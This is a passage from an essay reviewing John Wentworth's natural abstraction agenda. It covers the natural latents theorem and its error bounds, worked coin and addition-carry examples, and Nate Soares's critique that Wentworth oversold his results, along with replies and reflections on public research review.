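In 2023, Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right approach and said he had been working on them for a couple of months. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) drops both resampling and the infinite limit. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A natural latent over two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, must satisfy two conditions. "Mediation" means that the parts are independent once you know the latent, and "redundancy" means that you can work out the latent from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions, since you can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas and distant chunks share no other information.

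The main theorem takes any variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies mediation and any variable $\Lambda'$ that satisfies redundancy, and shows that $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Roughly, everything the two parts have in common has to go through $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ is something they have in common. When the conditions hold only approximately, with two parts,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

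The left side is how many bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remain when you know $\Lambda$. The error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far the parts are from being independent given $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after you see just one part.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents who make the same predictions about the parts and who each use some latent that fully explains how the parts are related. If the first agent's latent is natural, it must be a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that is. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use $X_1$ itself as its latent, or $X_2$, because once you know one part completely, there is no relation left to explain. So a latent that the first agent can always recover from the second's must be recoverable from each part.

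Their worked example uses the same kind of coin as the table above. Someone tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether most tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still somewhat useful.

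This meets the objection about infinity. Soares wanted a version that behaves well in finite cases, and this one gives an explicit error bound for 2,000 tosses. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so the data has to be grouped sensibly. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing them into two halves of 500.

The example is less impressive as a demonstration of natural latents, because the majority isn't one. If 900 tosses in the first batch were heads, you should expect about 900 in the second, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture that. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one of them. The coin's bias satisfies mediation, but you can't determine its exact value from 1,000 tosses. Rounding the bias more finely explains more of what the batches share, but makes the rounded value harder to determine from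 one batch. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, in an informal example without error figures, that a die's bias is an approximate natural latent between two halves of the rolls.

The theorems answer the objection about summaries less fully. If a latent is natural, the value you read from one part is a summary of that part that is no larger than the latent and keeps everything the part reveals about the other. So a small $\Theta$ does come with a small $G$. But this holds because redundancy is one of the conditions for a latent to be natural, and Soares had asked why the world satisfies conditions like that.

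Often no exact natural latent exists. One exists only when you can calculate some quantity with certainty from either part, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Two single tosses of the coin share 0.08 bits of information, but they have no exact natural latent, since nothing you can calculate from one toss is certain to match what you calculate from the other. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitions about where to look for natural latents, such as systems in which one component changes very slowly while the rest gets scrambled, but they don't show that windows or trees have them.

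The two agents also have to agree on how to divide the world into parts, so the example of the two particles still applies. Although the theorem allows small errors in mediation and redundancy, it requires the agents' predictions about the parts to match exactly, which could be a serious restriction. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index lists a June 2024 post titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures".

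### Which abstractions a mind would use

The theorem about natural latents does little to answer Soares's doubt that minds with different designs and goals would notice the same abstractions. It applies only to minds that already model both parts and explain everything the parts have in common. A mind whose goals never involve one of the parts has no reason to do that.

Even a mind that the theorem covers might not have the concept in any useful form. The second agent may use $X_1$ as its latent, which amounts to a complete recording of one part. You could work out the natural latent from the recording, but it would be odd to credit the agent with the concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner had made a similar criticism of the earlier theorems. If you scramble a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the result has maximal mutual information with the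 original but doesn't help anyone read it. Wentworth agreed and was already working on the problem.

Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively, without proof, that minds will converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited capacity should tend to use it.

They ran no experiments on neural networks for the paper. They cite earlier findings that different networks largely learn the same internal representations, which is evidence for convergence but doesn't show that those representations are natural latents. It may not be strong evidence about minds in general either, because the networks learned from photographs, text and code that people produced. Wentworth had run some simple checks in the summer of 2022 on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but these concerned information at a distance. One reader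 complained that his work was all about random variables and causal diagrams, and wanted to see it used to identify the concepts in an actual language model.

Soares was especially doubtful about using natural abstractions to describe human values. After reading a draft of the review, Wentworth told Soares that he had written one of his posts largely to respond on this point. In another discussion, Wentworth said he believes that the things people value are made up of natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. This makes his position easier to defend, since an AI could have the concepts of music and family without a concept of everything people care about. But Soares's doubt still applies, because an AI that picks out different abstractions might not have those concepts either.

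Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Harwood notes that an earlier post, "Natural abstractions are observer-dependent", covers much of the same ground. That post came out of a conversation with Wentworth.

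## Overselling, Wentworth's reply and the practice of public review

Soares accepted that Wentworth's theorems on abstraction were probably true. His complaint was that Wentworth oversold the work in the prose explaining what the theorems meant.

### The complaint

Soares looked for the mathematics behind these sentences and found that it didn't support them, or supported them only for someone who already shared Wentworth's intuitions. Few readers will do the same, so the rest have to trust a researcher who writes that a theorem shows something. If they can't, they can no longer build on results they haven't checked themselves. Soares described this trust as a social institution he wanted to protect, and he explicitly asked Wentworth to be more careful. He applied this standard only to people whose agendas were as coherent as Wentworth's, and he acknowledged that he might have misread Wentworth.

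Soares's example comes from Wentworth's post on the telephone theorem. Wentworth wrote that his theorems show that certain summaries of distant information are "estimates/distributions of deterministic (in the limit) constraints in the systems around us". But the theorem covers only what survives along an infinitely long chain. Wentworth's sentence also requires that real, finite systems come close to the infinite case, which the theorem doesn't establish. Wentworth did write "in the limit", but the phrase qualifies only "deterministic", and the systems around us are not at the limit.

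Chan, Lang and Jenner found a clearer case of overselling. Wentworth had claimed that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system. He later wrote that, if his proofs held up, this was "now basically proven", but added in the next sentence that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary, which was the subject of the claim. Wentworth admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had put it too strongly. His critics also doubted his statement that the core theory was 80% nailed down. They noted that in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but no major ones had appeared by March 2023.

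Overselling is different from being wrong, since a researcher can oversell a correct theorem. Wentworth's argument about markets was wrong, but once Soares had reduced it to Alice and Bob, anyone could see what it claimed and why it failed. Soares didn't object to suggestive mathematics presented as suggestive, and he wrote that he wouldn't have been exasperated if Wentworth had plainly been doing that.

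Overselling does the most harm in a long research programme, because later results depend on earlier ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agenda depends on three independent claims. If each has a 95% chance of being as well supported as its author says, the probability that all three are is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. At 70% each, it falls to 0.34. Part of Soares's complaint was that Wentworth drew wrong conclusions from weak technical work and then built on them enthusiastically.

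### The replies

In his draft, Soares suggested charitably that Wentworth might have meant only that he had some beliefs and, separately, some suggestive results that felt related to them. Wentworth commented "Nope!" and supplied a quotation. He had meant the mathematics to support his beliefs, so Soares could not attribute the dispute to a misunderstanding about tone.

A commenter on the published review, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had a very different impression and did not feel at all misled. Wentworth usually answered that he thought he was making progress but had nothing that would definitely convince anyone, which was fine in a field that hadn't yet settled on its basic questions and methods. The commenter acknowledged that much of this impression came from talking to Wentworth and that someone who knew only his posts might see it differently. But they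 had read many of the posts too and hadn't felt that he was selling anything.

Soares replied that Wentworth had given him the same caveats but had still oversold the results. He thought this was partly because Wentworth didn't understand the limits of his own theorems. He conceded that it is hard to tell whether someone has learned something from a piece of mathematics but can't say what, or doesn't understand it and is overselling it. He would have leaned towards the kinder interpretation if Wentworth had been better at explaining how trees or windows relate to the mathematics in messy, finite cases.

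Soares seems to have the stronger argument here. A general warning that the field is immature applies equally to every sentence Wentworth wrote, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to discount, whereas "basically proven" describes a specific claim. The reader who wanted to see the theory tried on an actual language model made a similar complaint in October 2023, writing under *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* that Wentworth's prose often led readers to expect useful concepts that the results didn't provide.

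Wentworth then partly agreed. He wrote that he and Soares had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a "local maximum". He said the estimate had since fallen, partly because of Soares's questions, and that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. But he doubted that this explained the whole difference between their views.

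Wentworth gave a fuller defence in the comments under *Natural Abstractions*. He argued that academic incentives push people to make their work defensible at the expense of finding things out, for instance by adding arbitrary assumptions just to turn a sketch into a complete proof. He knew that he would eventually need finite approximations but not what form they should take, so he included only as much precision in his proof sketches as he expected to keep after adding them. One of his critics sympathised, and admitted to having put things in past papers purely to make them defensible. But the critic had not realised from Wentworth's posts that Wentworth saw the results this way, because most of the writing had suggested that a large part of the theoretical work was done.

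That reply is a politer version of Soares's complaint. Wentworth's defence is a good reason to publish rough proofs, but it doesn't justify describing them as though the hard part were done. He seems to have mistakenly thought it mostly was. This would make him overconfident rather than misleading, which fits both "Nope!" and his later admission.

### Distillation

Soares also blamed the field for doing too little distillation, which means restating someone's technical claim in its simplest exact form so that others can check it. He considered this a large part of evaluating any abstract idea. For a claim like "markets are a better model of intelligence than agents", distillation means working towards a minimal example, such as two people who refuse two baskets. Soares had tried several times to explain his objection to Wentworth in general terms, but he couldn't get it across until he had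 that example. He knew of nobody else who had distilled Wentworth's claims, and he recommended the work to people who want to help with alignment but don't know how.

Chan, Lang and Jenner explained that imprecise claims are so laborious to criticize because a critic has to refute every version that readers could have in mind, whereas a single counterexample refutes a precise claim. Soares had run into this problem when his first counterexample to the resampling theorem violated a condition he hadn't known about.

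Wentworth had hoped that other people would do this work. In one post he wrote that he would handle some subtleties by "ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". His critics accepted the division of labour in principle, and cited the invention of the transistor as a case where people with different strengths worked well together. But two of his main theorems had been public for about a year and a half, and no one before them had fully formalised either. They concluded that researchers shouldn't count on others to formalise, explain or test their ideas when nobody has the job of doing so. A commenter on Soares's review was more scathing, writing that in other fields with smart people, informal results don't go unexamined for months. Money may help a little, since another reader gave *Natural Abstractions* a \$3,000 prize for distillation.

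The October 2023 dialogue is an example of distillation in practice. The user habryka, who was evaluating Wentworth's grant application, tried to understand his newer results by imagining two programs that add numbers, one using integers and the other floating-point arithmetic. Wentworth suggested looking at the carry. In 27 + 15 = 42, the ones digits are 7, 5 and 2, and the tens digits are 2, 1 and 4. The two groups affect each other only through the carried 1. If the input digits are random and independent, the ones digits give no further information about the tens digits once you know the carry.

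Wentworth doubted that the example contained an interesting quantity that you could also work out from either group alone, but the carry is one. You can get it from the ones digits, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, or from the tens digits, because 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so it is an exact natural latent. Therefore, if the floating-point program has any internal quantity that makes the two groups independent, that quantity must determine the carry.

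habryka then pointed out that nothing guarantees that a program has such a quantity inside it, since it could just be a giant table of precomputed answers. Wentworth said that was exactly right. He had some reasons to expect most systems to have one, but called that a separate story. Soares had wanted him to draw this sort of line between what a theorem proves and what its author expects.

### How public review differs from a journal's

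*Natural Abstractions* appeared on 16 March 2023, twelve days before Soares's review. Both assessed an agenda rather than a single paper and differed from ordinary peer review in several other ways.

| | Soares's review | The 16 March critique | Typical journal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | The central hope of an agenda, some of the mathematics behind it, and how the researcher presents it | An agenda's claims, proofs, methods and relevance to alignment | One manuscript |
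| Who chooses the reviewers | Soares volunteered | The three authors volunteered | An editor |
| What the researcher sees first | A draft | A draft, after discussions in person | The finished reports, usually unsigned |
| Who can answer | Wentworth and any forum user, in public | Wentworth and any forum user, in public | The researcher, usually in private |
| What follows | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | The editor accepts the paper, requests changes or rejects it |

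A journal editor could have made Wentworth remove "basically proven" before publication. But reviewers might still have accepted the telephone theorem, which is true, without asking how it contributed to the agenda. The most important gaps appear only when someone reads the posts together. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out, for example, that none of Wentworth's theorems implied that different minds would converge on the same abstractions, or that natural abstractions form a discrete set.

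Volunteers also choose what they review. Soares spent so long on Wentworth's work because he had tried to fulfil the same hope himself, which made him an unusually motivated reader. But a research agenda that interests no one of his standing may never get such a review.

Open comments brought in people an editor might not have thought to ask. Kosoy, who directs AI research at ALTER, praised the 16 March critique and added a weakness it had missed. Kosoy argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, someone needs to study learning itself, including how much data and computation it takes to learn a given abstraction. A physicist wrote that researchers on quantum theory had also tried to identify special variables by their redundancy, and had found that the answer depended on how they divided up the system. Several of them used locality in space to choose the division,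 much as Wentworth had proposed.

The comments on Soares's review were less even in quality. Readers told him more than once that he had garbled the example of the two baskets. Someone who had not read Wentworth's post suggested that the problem with infinity goes away because the theorem covers only facts with finite uncertainty. But the problem remains for the coin with an unknown bias, even though one toss carries at most one bit of uncertainty.

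### Showing drafts

Soares's 2022 post of imagined dialogues is a good argument for showing people what you plan to say about them before you publish it. Wentworth had to use the comments to correct the part written for him, and anyone who read only the post would have kept the wrong impression. The 2023 review, by contrast, already had Wentworth's "Nope!" in a footnote when it came out.

Talking to the researcher can also reveal problems that are hard to find in the published work, as when Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that one of his proofs was wrong.

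Sharing a draft review with the researcher means waiting for comments, and the researcher might use the draft to prepare a rebuttal or press for gentler wording. A reviewer who has had a lot of help from the researcher may also find it harder to be blunt. Soares's review shows little sign of softening, since Wentworth saw the draft and "oversold and underwhelming" stayed in. The long delay came from the unfinished distillation, not from sharing the draft.

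Soares acknowledged that Wentworth might have changed during the delay between their conversations and the review. He also left out both of his counterexamples, because finding them in the chat logs would have delayed the review further. The omission is a little awkward in a review that asks Wentworth to make his claims traceable. Still, it was probably better to publish an incomplete review than none. One commenter moved closer to Soares's view after reading it. Another, who worked in AI and academia, was glad to see established researchers examining each other's approaches and thought it would help them build on each other's work.

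### What the longer critique achieved

One of the three authors later said he was proud of how *Natural Abstractions* had separated the agenda's claims and stood by its criticisms, but was less sure that it had been useful. He had written it partly because many newcomers seemed excited about natural abstractions and some were too optimistic about the progress so far. Afterwards people talked about the subject much less. He guessed this was because Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer mentoring in a training programme for new researchers, while other topics, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, had drawn attention. He thought people might also have quietly become more pessimistic.

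Soares also regretted not conveying his overall feeling about the work. In the comments, he and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree, yet he still thought Wentworth's writing was "wildly more optimistic" than his own views. If he did it again, he would focus on a few key points and try less hard to be comprehensive.

Soares's review stated a clear opinion, something one reader had found missing from the longer critique. But it lacked the formal proofs and careful breakdown that made the critique useful for reference. Another reader reported repeatedly using the critique to explain the hypothesis to people, so it may have stayed useful as an introduction for longer than it did as a warning.

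### Other reviews, and an argument against them

Public criticism of an agenda can be much shorter than either of these. A few paragraphs can be enough when the dispute is about concepts and there is no proof to reconstruct. In *ricraz's Shortform*, ricraz criticised shard theory, which explains a mind's values as the product of many small, context-dependent influences called shards. He thought there was a useful version of the idea, in which simple rules combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at each level, but that the theory's advocates went out of their way to avoid it. As evidence, he quoted their statements that shards are not full subagents and that most of them optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

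Wentworth has also criticised other researchers' work. *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Shortform* describes an "explosive postmortem" in which Wentworth declared almost all alignment research to be trash. Because he was judging a whole field, he could hardly give each agenda the attention that Soares had given Wentworth's.

Some readers thought people should leave researchers like Wentworth alone. In the comments on *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a user called Emrik argued that someone who has to justify his work to others will start looking for ideas that are easy to explain. Suppose a funder wants projects in the top 10% for impact and in the top 10% for ease of explanation. If the two qualities are unrelated, only 1% of projects qualify, and the funder misses nine in ten high-impact projects. Emrik granted that the pressure to explain their work stops beginners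 from fooling themselves, but thought experienced thinkers outgrow the need for it.

The calculation applies to funders who make clear explanations a condition of support. Neither Soares nor the other three critics had asked for that condition. Wentworth is also a poor example of someone who has outgrown outside checks. He said that Soares's questions helped him correct his estimate of how widely his theorems applied. When another commenter, Zvi, objected to making Wentworth explain his progress to keep his funding, Wentworth replied that the discussion had been about something else. He and Lorell wanted outside signals to check that they hadn't lost contact with reality, and they hoped to get better signals from building products than from other people's commentary on their technical work. Joseph Bloom, who had worked at a startup, warned them that building products and doing science at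 the same time can be quite difficult.
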